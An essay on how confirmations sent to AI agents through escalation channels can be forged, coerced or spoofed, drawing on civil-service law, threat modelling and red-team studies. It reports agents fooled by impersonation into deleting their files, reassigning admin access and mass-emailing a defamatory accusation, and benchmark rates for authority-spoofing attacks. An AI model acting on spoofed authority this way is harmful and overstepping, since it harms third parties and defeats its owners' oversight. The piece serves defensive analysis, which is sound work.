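# Forged and Coerced Confirmations in AI Escalation Channels

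## How an AI escalates a doubtful order, and where the path can be attacked

An escalation channel is the route by which an AI system refers a doubtful order to someone else and receives an answer. People in government have long had such routes. A soldier who doubts an order can ask a military lawyer, and a civil servant can write to the agency's legal office or to its inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the agency. The reviewing office is the body with the power to judge whether the order is lawful. A confirmation is the answer that permits the AI to carry out the order. The AI's principal is the person or office whose instructions it should follow.

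Governments are handing more of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. An escalation channel would let an agent stop and ask for confirmation when an order looks unlawful. The channel also creates a target, because someone who once had to win over a whole staff of officials might now only need to fake or extort one confirmation.

### Why an AI should be able to stop

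On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that a colonel in the Capital Defense Command three times refused to let the troops' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because the mission lacked clear objectives, and that the troops reached the Assembly more than 40 minutes late. It also reports that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition instead of handing it out. The Assembly voted to end martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, so the helicopters' delay took up more than a quarter of the time before the vote. The colonel could hold the helicopters because information was missing, without first deciding whether martial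 law was constitutional.

Refusal of this sort is an unreliable safeguard. The troops reached the Assembly, where lawmakers and citizens had barricaded the entrances, and several senior officials went along with the plan. A trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026, and gave his former defence minister 30 years and the former national police chief 12 (appeals were under way when Just Security published its account). Still, a plan that depends on many people can fail at many points, and automation may remove those points.

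*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) takes up that dependence on human staff. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats, some of whom may refuse to carry out orders that AI agents might not refuse. The paper contrasts two kinds of AI agent that are loyal to their principal. An "AI henchman" weighs the legal consequences and breaks the law whenever the principal stands to gain on balance. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders, and illegal means to lawful ends, even when they would serve the principal. To make that duty a legal one, the paper proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties without necessarily having any rights.

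The case O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* is strongest for governments. They point out that the threat of prosecution restrains human officials, while an AI agent has no innate fear of punishment. Lawsuits are a weak substitute, because immunity doctrines often protect the state and its employees. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that scholars meeting in Cambridge in August 2025 disagreed about how well liability would discipline companies that use AI agents. Few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they follow the law. They insist on this most for agents with coercive powers such as surveillance and prosecution.

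*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar worry by asking how someone might seize a state. It sets out three risks from AI that surpasses top human experts. Leaders could staff institutions with AI openly loyal to them, developers could build in secret loyalties, and a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Escalation mainly helps against open loyalty, since an AI with a secret master would have no reason to ask an honest question. Forethought expects pressure for lawful systems, especially in the military, but notes that a head of state can appeal to legitimate authority and that a crisis cuts scrutiny short. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders as the kind of check that could vanish, leaving nobody to "refuse or slow-roll" an unlawful order.

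A duty to refuse illegal orders does not settle what an AI should do when it cannot tell whether an order is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as an open question. An agent that acts on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. An agent that predicts how a court would rule has a human authority to follow, but many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. They think an agent should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, though doing so at every legal question would make it far less efficient. Forethought adds that the AI may lack the context to judge. The argument for an escalation channel seems strongest in that case, because legal skill does not supply a missing fact. But the AI's conduct then depends on the answer it gets. Forethought worries that leaders will craft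 justifications good enough to persuade a military AI, and a leader who could forge a confirmation would not need to craft one.

### The six steps

In a hypothetical case, an official tells a ministry's AI to compile the location histories of 400 protest organisers, without citing a warrant. The AI asks the ministry's legal office whether it may go ahead, and a reply arrives that reads "confirmed". There are six steps between the order and the outcome.

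1. Doubt. The AI compares the order with what it knows of the law, and stops. Here the missing warrant and the political role of the targets give it reason to. Had the order falsely cited a warrant, the AI might have found nothing to question.
2. Referral. The AI sends the order, its question and the relevant facts to the reviewing office. The wording matters: a lawyer who reads about "400 persons of interest" judges a different case from one who reads about 400 protest organisers.
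3. Review. Someone at the office works out whether the order is lawful. That takes time, access to the facts and the freedom to say no.
4. Answer. The decision travels back as a message. The AI did not witness the review and has only what arrives.
5. Execution. The AI compiles the histories or declines to. Other people may act on the confirmation too, such as a database administrator who opens the telephone records because the legal office has apparently cleared the request.
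6. Record. The order, the question, the answer and the action go into a log that auditors, legislators or a court can read later.

The AI could receive the word "confirmed" whether the review was careful, hurried or skipped. From the word alone, it can't tell who wrote it, whether that person had the authority to decide, or which order they were looking at. Computer security has separate tools for checking each of these.

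### What a message can prove

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes that the sender has the power to give the order or approval. A reply can easily pass one check and fail the other. It may genuinely come from a lawyer in the ministry's procurement team who has no say over surveillance. Or it may carry the name of the chief legal officer, who does have that power, but have been written by somebody else. A system must check both identity and authority to reject both replies.

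A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing the file changes the hash, even if only one name on the list of 400 is replaced. Forethought recommends that AI developers hash a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, store the hash in several safe places, and regularly check the weights against it to detect tampering. The same kind of check could show whether the order the AI is about to execute is the one the legal office reviewed. But anyone can compute a hash, including a forger, and the hash doesn't identify who computed it, so the check is only as reliable as the source of the reference hash.

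A digital signature identifies the signer of a message. It is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Usually, the signer's software hashes the message and uses the secret key to compute the signature from that hash. The recipient's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the message. If the check passes, someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this message, provided the underlying mathematics holds.

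If the legal office signs the full text of the order together with its approval, the signature is valid only for that order, a property known as binding. A signature on the word "confirmed" alone would be valid under any order. In either case, a valid signature does not show that the key's owner made it, or that the owner was acting freely.

### A threat model of human oversight

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem, how an attacker could subvert the people who supervise an AI system. The researchers, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, use threat modelling, a standard exercise in computer security. The analyst diagrams the parties and the data that flows between them, marks where privileges change, works through the possible kinds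 of attack, and looks for countermeasures.

Their diagram has six parties: the users, the AI system, the oversight personnel, the IT system that supports those personnel, their superiors in the organisation, and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. It also shows five privilege boundaries. The first two separate users from the AI system and from the overseers, both of which have more rights than users do. The third separates the AI system from the overseers, who must be able to intervene in it. The fourth separates the overseers from their superiors, who have the highest privileges and send them instructions. The fifth separates the overseers from the advisory board, which has no privileges inside the system.

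A ministry's legal office corresponds roughly to the oversight personnel in Ditz and colleagues' model, but in a ministry the superior may be the person who wants the doubtful order carried out. The attackers Ditz and colleagues name are criminals, foreign governments and AI agents that try to evade oversight. Their model treats superiors mainly as a source of legitimate instructions and as people whom an attacker might impersonate.

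The table sorts the kinds of attack using STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six classes of threat. The right-hand column applies each class to the ministry.

| Class | What the attacker does | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity, often with stolen credentials | The "confirmed" comes from someone outside the legal office |
| Tampering | Changes data, messages or the system's behaviour | The list of names changes after the lawyer has read it |
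| Repudiation | Performs forbidden operations that the system fails to trace | The lawyer denies having approved, and no reliable log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Reads confidential data | The official learns which lawyer has the file |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | The AI's question never reaches the office |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond the assigned role | The official who gave the order can also approve it |

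Ditz and colleagues also include bribery and coercion, which they say cybersecurity research usually neglects. They borrow four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: overseers must understand the system, be able to intervene in it, control their own actions and have fitting intentions. Coercion takes away overseers' control over their actions, and bribery corrupts their intentions. They classify both as repudiation threats because a bribed or threatened overseer can perform forbidden operations and, with access to the logs, hide them.

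Logging only partly addresses forged and coerced confirmations. If a lawyer approves the order because someone has threatened her family, the log may accurately show that she approved it with her own key, and better logging would not have helped her.

The paper analyses an abstract system. It tests no attacks and gives no figures for how often an attack succeeds or how much a defence helps. An appendix applies the method to an AI that helps doctors read retinal scans, with one sample threat for each class. The paper describes its countermeasures, which include encryption, staff training and mock attacks by independent testers, as a minimal set, and leaves measuring their effectiveness to future research. The model is good evidence that these openings exist in principle, but it provides no basis for ranking them.

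### Where the four attacks fall

A person who wants a false confirmation can bypass the reviewing office, coerce the reviewer, pose as a higher authority, or forge or alter an approval. These methods compromise the escalation path at different points.

An attacker can get around the office at the referral step by sending the question to somebody who will say yes, or by giving the office a compliant new head. Later checks may then all succeed, because the answer is authentic and its author may even have the formal power to give it. If the attacker instead coerces the office during its review, the resulting message is also authentic, comes from the right office and concerns the right order, but the AI cannot see the faulty judgement behind it.

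An attacker who poses as a higher authority corrupts the answer, because the AI treats a claimed identity as a proven one. The attacker can also stop the AI from referring the order at all, since a message that seems to come from the minister may persuade the AI that it had no reason to doubt. Forged, altered and reused approvals affect the stage between answer and execution. The AI may accept an approval that nobody gave, or a real approval for one action, such as the legal office's confirmation of a request about four suspects named in a warrant, may be attached to another.

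When an order is carried out, people other than the AI may also be deceived. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. They ask whom the prisoner could sue. When they replace the human warden with an AI, they find no remedy against the medical staff either, because the warden deceived the staff. The forged note makes an unlawful instruction look lawful to the people who carry it out, regardless of what legal effect a genuine confirmation would have had.

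An attacker can also falsify or destroy the record afterwards. In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon in a separate case. AP's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that his offences included falsifying the official martial law proclamation to cover up his failure to let the cabinet deliberate, and later destroying the document. The court that convicted him of insurrection judged each defendant by what they had known. It acquitted two others, a retired colonel and a police official, because the evidence did not establish that they had recognised and agreed to the plan's purpose. If an AI had carried the orders, much of the evidence would have been its log of who asked, who answered and what information they had at the time.

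## What a superior's confirmation changes in law

In some legal systems, a confirmation obliges the official who asked for it to carry out the order, and moves responsibility for the order's lawfulness to a superior. Someone who could forge a confirmation would therefore gain an official who would carry out the order and have a good excuse for doing so.

### Germany: object twice, then obey

German officials call the procedure remonstration. Its rules are in section 36 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Beamtenstatusgesetz* (2008), the Civil Servants Status Act, which covers officials of the federal states and municipalities. These officials carry full personal responsibility for the lawfulness of their official acts, yet they must also follow their superiors' orders. When an order looks unlawful, they have to proceed in steps:

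1. The official raises the doubt without delay, starting with the immediate superior.
2. If that superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the official must take it to the next higher superior.
3. If the higher superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, and the confirmation lifts the official's personal responsibility.
4. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.

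The official has no duty to comply, and remains responsible, if the act would violate human dignity. The same holds for a crime or a regulatory offence (a lesser breach that carries a fine), but only if the official can recognise it as one.

These exceptions apply even in an emergency. If delay would be dangerous and there is no time to reach the higher superior, the official must act at once and still gets the release, except for a recognisable crime. The superior who gave the order must put it in writing if the official asks immediately afterwards.

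Suppose a human clerk, rather than an AI, receives the order to compile the location histories of 400 protest organisers. The section head stands by the order, and the head of department confirms it. The clerk would then have to run the search unless it violated human dignity or the clerk could see that it was an offence. The head of department would be responsible for the confirmation.

Neither superior has to be a lawyer or to be independent of whoever wants the data. VBE NRW's *Remonstration*, a note from a teachers' union, says the procedure is meant to let the agency check itself and to release the official from liability. The self-check is weak when the order comes from the top, because each step takes the objection closer to the person who wants the order carried out. The release can also add little protection. The union points out that teachers generally don't need it, because they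 are personally liable only for intent and gross negligence anyway.

People who work with the procedure sometimes shorten it. *Remonstration* (Personalrat Förderschulen und Klinikschulen bei der Bezirksregierung Münster, 2019), a staff council's leaflet for special-school teachers, tells them to comply as soon as the head teacher upholds the order and to take their objection higher afterwards if they wish. It treats them as free of responsibility from that point. Under the statute, the duty to comply and the release from responsibility both begin only after the higher superior confirms the order. An AI that learned the rule from such summaries could learn a weaker one, under which an attacker would have to corrupt only one superior.

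Section 36 does not cover an official who obeys a forged confirmation, because on its wording the release depends on a confirmation and nobody gave one. The official would probably avoid discipline and liability anyway, since the Act makes a breach of duty a disciplinary offence only if the official was at fault, and requires compensation only for intent or gross negligence. The superior named on the forgery did nothing, so only the forger is left to hold responsible, if they can be found.

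A confirmation sent to an AI may also mislead the people who carry out the order. The database administrator who opens the telephone records because "legal has cleared it" may feel covered, but the German release applies only to officials who objected, and the administrator never did. That false sense of protection is enough to launder an order, which means using a confirmation to make an unlawful order look lawful to those who execute it.

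### Austria: an unrepeated order lapses

Under Austria's civil service law, reproduced online in JUSLINE's *§ 44 BDG 1979 Dienstpflichten gegenüber Vorgesetzten*, officials may refuse an order that comes from an office without authority over the matter or that would have them break the criminal law. If they think an order is unlawful for any other reason, they must tell the superior before they comply, unless danger means the measure can't wait. The superior must then issue the order in writing, or it counts as withdrawn.

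The right to refuse an order from an office that lacks the competence to give it is a check on authorisation, and an authentic order can still fail that check. The rule on writing puts the burden on the superior, because the official has no order left to obey if no written one arrives. Germany's section 36 does not cancel an order when the superior stays silent, and a spoken confirmation is enough unless the official asks for a written one.

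*RS Vwgh 1990/10/22 89/12/0026* (1990), a ruling of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, requires the superior to confirm the order by writing it out again, even if the original was already in writing. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2004) held that an official who has objected has no duty to comply until the written confirmation comes.

An objection made after an order has first been carried out does not normally suspend the duty to obey, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2018/11/20 Ro 2018/12/0016* (2018). A police officer in Carinthia had been removed from a posting at a border crossing and barred from outside duty alone, and had followed both orders without formally objecting. A lower court thought the officer could still object because the orders applied afresh each working day. The higher court disagreed, describing the objection as a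 kind of early warning system meant to stop an unlawful order before anyone first carries it out. The officer could still ask for a formal ruling on whether the orders were lawful. If an AI finishes a task in seconds, there would be very little time to object before the order is carried out.

Once the written order arrives, the official must usually follow it, even if it is unlawful. The exceptions are orders from an office without authority to give them and orders to commit a crime. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's federal administrative court, also excludes arbitrary orders. It applied the rule to a Patent Office official, who had to follow an order once it was repeated in writing. Austrian law therefore requires better evidence than German law that somebody stands behind the order, but the superior who gave it can also repeat it, so no second person has to check whether it is lawful.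 Section 44 also contains no release from responsibility like the one in German law. A written order would still be worth forging in Austria, because the forgery would appear to revive the duty to obey.

### The United States: a presumption and a gloss

The US military has no fixed procedure of objection and confirmation. Military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* (2020) bases a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, whoever gives them, on the oath of service. Maurer, a retired military lawyer, agrees in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026) that this duty is a strong professional norm, but finds no criminal penalty for violating it and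 no exact definition of an unlawful order in military law.

Courts mostly consider the effect of a superior's confirmation after the act, when a defendant claims to have followed orders. That defence fails if the defendant knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The leading case concerns Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said a captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 people, and the appeal court held that even the most ignorant soldier must know not to kill infants and unarmed civilians who could not resist.

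Few orders are as clear as that. Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, counted 42 citations of the Calley decision since 1973 and found that no court had relied on it to decide whether an order was manifestly illegal. Yet a subordinate who misjudges an order risks punishment either way. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer carries up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime, while obeying an unlawful order can lead to a trial for the act itself.

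Ghiotto, a former Air Force lawyer, argues that a president can exploit this uncertainty by giving an order a "gloss of lawfulness". In the article's central hypothetical, a president who has lost an election orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy special operations unit, to kill the winner. The order must pass through at least three people, any of whom could refuse, so the president first makes it look lawful. The Insurrection Act allows a president to use troops at home after deciding that an insurrection exists, and the president declares that the rival is causing one. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, then writes a supporting memo.

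By the time the order reaches an officer, it appears to have had serious legal scrutiny. Ghiotto thinks officers would be reluctant to look further, although the lawyers may have considered only whether the president had the authority to issue an order, not whether this one was lawful. Unlike a German confirmation, the memo does not formally release anybody from responsibility. It can still matter in court later, because the test is whether a person of ordinary sense would have recognised the order as criminal, and such a person may not recognise a crime in something that government lawyers have approved. For the same reason, the memo may also persuade the officer at the time.

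*Good Governance Paper No. 21* is more hopeful about legal review. It describes a compact in which troops obey and the chain of command, in return, has lawyers check its orders, so that no private has to assess the legality of a weapon. The armed forces had about 4,600 uniformed lawyers when Just Security published the paper. In 2003 the services' top lawyers objected to "enhanced interrogation techniques" even though Justice Department memos, later withdrawn, had found them lawful. Ghiotto doubts that military lawyers can generally provide this check, because they face career pressures, have incomplete information and are used to serving the commander.

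There is little data to settle the disagreement. Ghiotto relies on legal analysis and personal experience, and Maurer knows of no study of what leads service members without legal training to judge an order lawful. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 paratroopers from the late 1970s. The soldiers most committed to the military were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but they did not favour obeying definitely illegal ones. If soldiers still think this way, a document that moves an order out of the "definitely illegal" category could make a large difference to whether they obey it.

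The recent US attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs show how hard it can be to judge an official legal view from outside. Maurer counts at least 35 strikes in 2025, carried out despite objections from senior military lawyers, and reports that most expert commentators think them illegal. Turse's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley asked a senior military lawyer for advice before ordering a second strike on one boat, which killed the survivors of the first. The question reached a lawyer, as it should in an escalation channel, but this alone does not show that the strike was lawful. The government has also tried to keep its legal memo on the campaign secret. *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*, a press release from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which campaigns against the strikes,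 reports that a court rejected most of the government's reasons for secrecy and ordered that a judge review the memo in private.

Troops face risks whether they carry out the strikes or refuse. Campbell (2026) reports in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* that a UN expert has said the strikes may be war crimes, but that troops who refuse could face serious consequences. Maurer (2026) discusses in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* how hard it is to decide whom a later administration should prosecute.

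### False, mistaken and dishonest confirmations

An AI that acts on a bad confirmation may have received any of three things.

| Confirmation | What has happened | Can authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False | Nobody with the power to confirm this order has done so | Often, if the AI also checks authority and binding |
| Mistaken | The right person confirmed it honestly but got the law or the facts wrong | No |
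| Dishonest | The right person confirmed it knowing that it was unlawful | No, though a signature leaves evidence |

Authentication works best against forged confirmations. If an outsider writes "confirmed" under the chief legal officer's name, the missing or invalid signature reveals the forgery. A genuine signature from the procurement lawyer would pass that test, so the AI must also check who may approve surveillance. If somebody attaches the legal office's real approval of four suspects to the list of 400 organisers, the AI can detect the swap only if the approval is bound to the original request.

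These checks cannot catch an honest mistake. Ghiotto gives the example of a soldier who fires on a hospital, knowing that the law protects hospitals but believing a superior's assurance that the enemy runs a command post inside. The soldier's mistake about the facts would be a defence. Whether the superior believed the same false report or lied, the assurance would be authentic and the soldier innocent. A legal office that approves the ministry's search based on a misleading description makes the same kind of mistake.

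A dishonest confirmation also passes every check on identity and authority, and so does one that a reviewer gives under threat. Better authentication could even make such a confirmation more dangerous, because people who see a valid signature may assume that somebody has done the legal work too. In 2003, a second group of lawyers with its own view of the law exposed the weakness of the interrogation memos without needing to doubt who had written them.

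Authentication may still deter some dishonesty. A superior who has to sign a confirmation can't easily deny it later, and under the German rule the signature would show who had taken on responsibility. Honest superiors also have reason to want signatures, because a forger could otherwise shift the blame to them. The deterrent is weaker against someone who can't be prosecuted. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute criminal immunity for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A soldier who carries out a president's order has no such immunity and may be convicted if a court finds that the order was clearly illegal.

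### Whether a confirmation should ever unlock a crime

German, Austrian and US law all set some limit on the effect of a superior's word. A similar rule for AI would let a confirmation settle a doubt about the law but never authorize a plainly criminal act. This rule holds whether the confirmation is false, mistaken or dishonest. An AI that won't kill unarmed prisoners on anyone's authority does not need to work out whether the approval is forged. Forgers would also have less to gain, since no forged message could authorize the worst acts.

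The main objection is that an AI may misjudge whether an order is plainly criminal. It might see a crime where there is none and then reject every correction, including one from an honest court. For example, an order to fire on a hospital looks plainly criminal to an AI that doesn't know what is inside. An AI that lacks a fact or is persuaded by a clever memo may also mistake a crime for an ordinary legal question and let a confirmation settle it.

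The objection seems to me a reason to draw the category narrowly.

Mark Osiel, a legal scholar whom Ghiotto quotes, wrote that an act is not manifestly illegal if one needs "a trip to the library" to discover that it is wrong. An AI always has the library at hand, so a test based on what is plain to the AI would cover a great deal of contested law. A better test is what is plain to an ordinary person. Maurer proposes a similar test for soldiers, under which an order is patently illegal if recognising the crime takes no judgement about the situation. Torturing a prisoner would qualify, but the hospital strike would not, because its legality depends on the facts.

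Under a narrow rule, some of the AI's mistakes would also be worse than others. If it wrongly refuses a task, people can usually still do it themselves and take responsibility for it, but a wrongful killing can't be undone. This argument is weaker where only the AI could act in time.

Many unlawful orders fall outside a narrow rule, probably including the search for the 400 organisers. Whether that search is a crime depends on whether a warrant exists and what it covers, which an ordinary person could not tell from the order. The AI would have to ask, and a bare "confirmed" should not satisfy it because that doesn't supply the warrant. If the legal office sends the warrant, the AI can compare the names on it with the list and check with the issuing court. If the AI accepts the office's word instead, a forger only needs to imitate the office.

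## Impersonating a higher authority

People rarely check that a superior is who they claim to be. They usually accept a title, a uniform or a familiar voice as proof, because checking takes time and may offend a genuine superior. An impostor only has to supply those signs. In the ministry, an impostor could message the AI in the minister's name and claim that the legal office has already cleared the search for the 400 protest organisers, or that the search is too urgent to refer.

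### Telephoned orders in hospitals

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested how nurses on duty respond to a doctor they have never met. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses under a made-up name, said he was a doctor, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". The drug was fictitious, but the ward's cabinet held a bottle of it, labeled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The caller promised to sign the order later. Hospital rules barred nurses from acting on such an order by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses would have given the drug.

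The nurses had only the caller's word that he was a doctor. But even a real doctor had no right to give this order by telephone, so a nurse could have refused it without checking who was calling.

When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose, nearly the opposite of the original result. This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues. The caller also used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, which should have made the order more persuasive. Both samples were small, and Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the comparison which change made the difference.

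Like the nurses who knew Valium, an AI that knows the law can recognise some bad orders regardless of who sends them. It can also consult the reviewing office, as those nurses could consult their colleagues. If an impostor persuades the AI that it needn't ask anyone, it acts without a second opinion, as Hofling's nurses did.

### Faces, voices and police accounts

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid fraudsters about 25 million US dollars. The employee had doubted an emailed request for a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, imitations made with AI. The employee was right to look for confirmation, but did so on a call that the fraudsters had arranged.

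Forged emergency data requests are closer to the ministry's case. Internet companies normally want a warrant or another legal order before they give the police a user's data. US law lets them skip this when someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police officers. Hackers have sent such requests from hacked police email accounts, so the address was genuine and any reply would have reached the hackers. The emergency rule also means that no judge reviews the request first. The emergency clause in Germany's section 36 has a similar weakness.

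In May 2025 the FBI warned that people impersonating senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In June somebody posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. A recognisable voice used to be fairly good evidence of who was calling, at least between people who knew each other, but it is now weak evidence when the supposed caller has speeches online, as nearly every minister does.

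### What AI agents accept as proof

An AI agent that receives a written message has even less information about the sender than Hofling's nurses had about their caller. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own files and access to Discord, a chat service.

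One researcher used the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent had no memory of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. It then deleted its memory and settings files and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Later, a researcher impersonated the owner in the same way to report a false emergency, and the agent emailed a defamatory accusation to its whole contact list.

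The agent failed because it treated a label that anyone can change as proof of identity. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, but this works only on platforms that have such IDs.

In another of their cases, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected this story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to the owner. The owner answered that he was still himself, and the agents treated this as conclusive, even though a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

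The check provided almost no evidence that the account was safe, because the real owner and a thief would both almost certainly say yes. The odds that the account is safe after the answer equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability that the owner would give that answer divided by the probability that a thief would. Here that ratio is about one, so if the agents had thought the odds were nine to one before asking, they should still have thought so afterwards. The agents were also reassured by agreeing with each other, although both relied on the same account.

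The researcher then offered other proof, including a photograph, and the agents rejected all of it. One objected that accepting it would let the sender decide what counts as proof. This reasoning is sound, but it would also have left a real owner who had lost both accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust. To prevent that, the owner and the agents would have needed to agree on a fallback beforehand.

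Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point to another case from the same experiment, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner, so the escalation channel provided no independent check.

*Agents of Chaos* is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do. Shapira and colleagues describe their tests as exploratory, and several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. An agent also refused more than 14 versions of a message with fake administrator tags. The agent fooled by the display name ran on Kimi K2.5, while the two that received the email ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the cases don't show which kind of impersonation is harder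 to resist.

Asking a language model to devise its own identity check can lead it to accept a claim it had said it could not verify. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them. All five replied that they could not verify this. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write a test to distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined because it had no reliable way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers could only show what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

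The answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations, so any well-informed stranger could have given them. Some questions were about company secrets, but the models had no record to check the answers against, so they judged how much a reply sounded like a developer's.

The false verdicts did not unlock anything. Qwen and Mistral wrote that the user had gained no new access, and Llama still refused to hand over passwords and similar secrets. This is only partly reassuring because Abbas and Xu tested conversations, not an agent using tools. They conclude that proof of identity must come from a component outside the model, and that nothing the model writes should change a user's permissions. If the ministry's AI could record "identity confirmed: minister" in its own memory, later steps might rely on that entry.

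False authority can also reach an agent through its working files. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and files for particular kinds of work. The user's request was always harmless, and the attack was in the skill or in nearby files. Six of the 155 test cases involved what the benchmark calls approval and authority spoofing. These attacks succeeded in 27 of 54 runs across nine combinations of agent software and model.

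| Agent software | Model | Successful spoofing attacks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 6 |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 2 |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |

Six cases are too few to rank the systems, and newer models have since replaced several of them. Still, the gap between one successful attack and six is large, and no system resisted every attack.

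In an example from a neighbouring category, an agent has to find fraudulent invoices, some of which name a bank account that doesn't match the supplier's. A planted file marks the mismatches as already reviewed and harmless. When the attack works, the agent produces a plausible fraud report that leaves out invoices it should have flagged. The attack doesn't need to give the agent an order, because the agent accepts a status label as evidence that someone with authority has looked at the problem, much as the ministry's AI might accept a note in the file that reads "cleared by legal".

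In a trial on 60 of the cases, Jin and colleagues gave Codex written rules about which materials to trust. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer of its tasks. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), another set of security tests, accounts for this trade-off. In one test, a caller claims a manager's authorisation to change an email address, and in another, a genuine customer passes verification and asks for a refund, so an agent that refused everyone would pass only the first.

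### Ranking messages by their source

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal orders. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an action is permissible depends on who is acting and for whom, which current agents cannot reliably tell. A language model receives its instructions and everything it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can look much like a sentence from its owner.

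AI companies try to solve this by labelling the parts of the stream. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a role. The application sets the role from outside, so neither the model nor a person typing into the conversation can choose it. The order of authority is:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation.
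2. System: further rules from OpenAI, including those it sends in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.
6. No authority: the model's own earlier messages, the output of tools, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages.

If the ministry built its AI on such a model, the ministry is the developer and the official is a user. An official who types "I am the minister" still has only a user's authority. If the AI uses a mail tool to open an email from the minister's address, the instructions in that email carry no authority.

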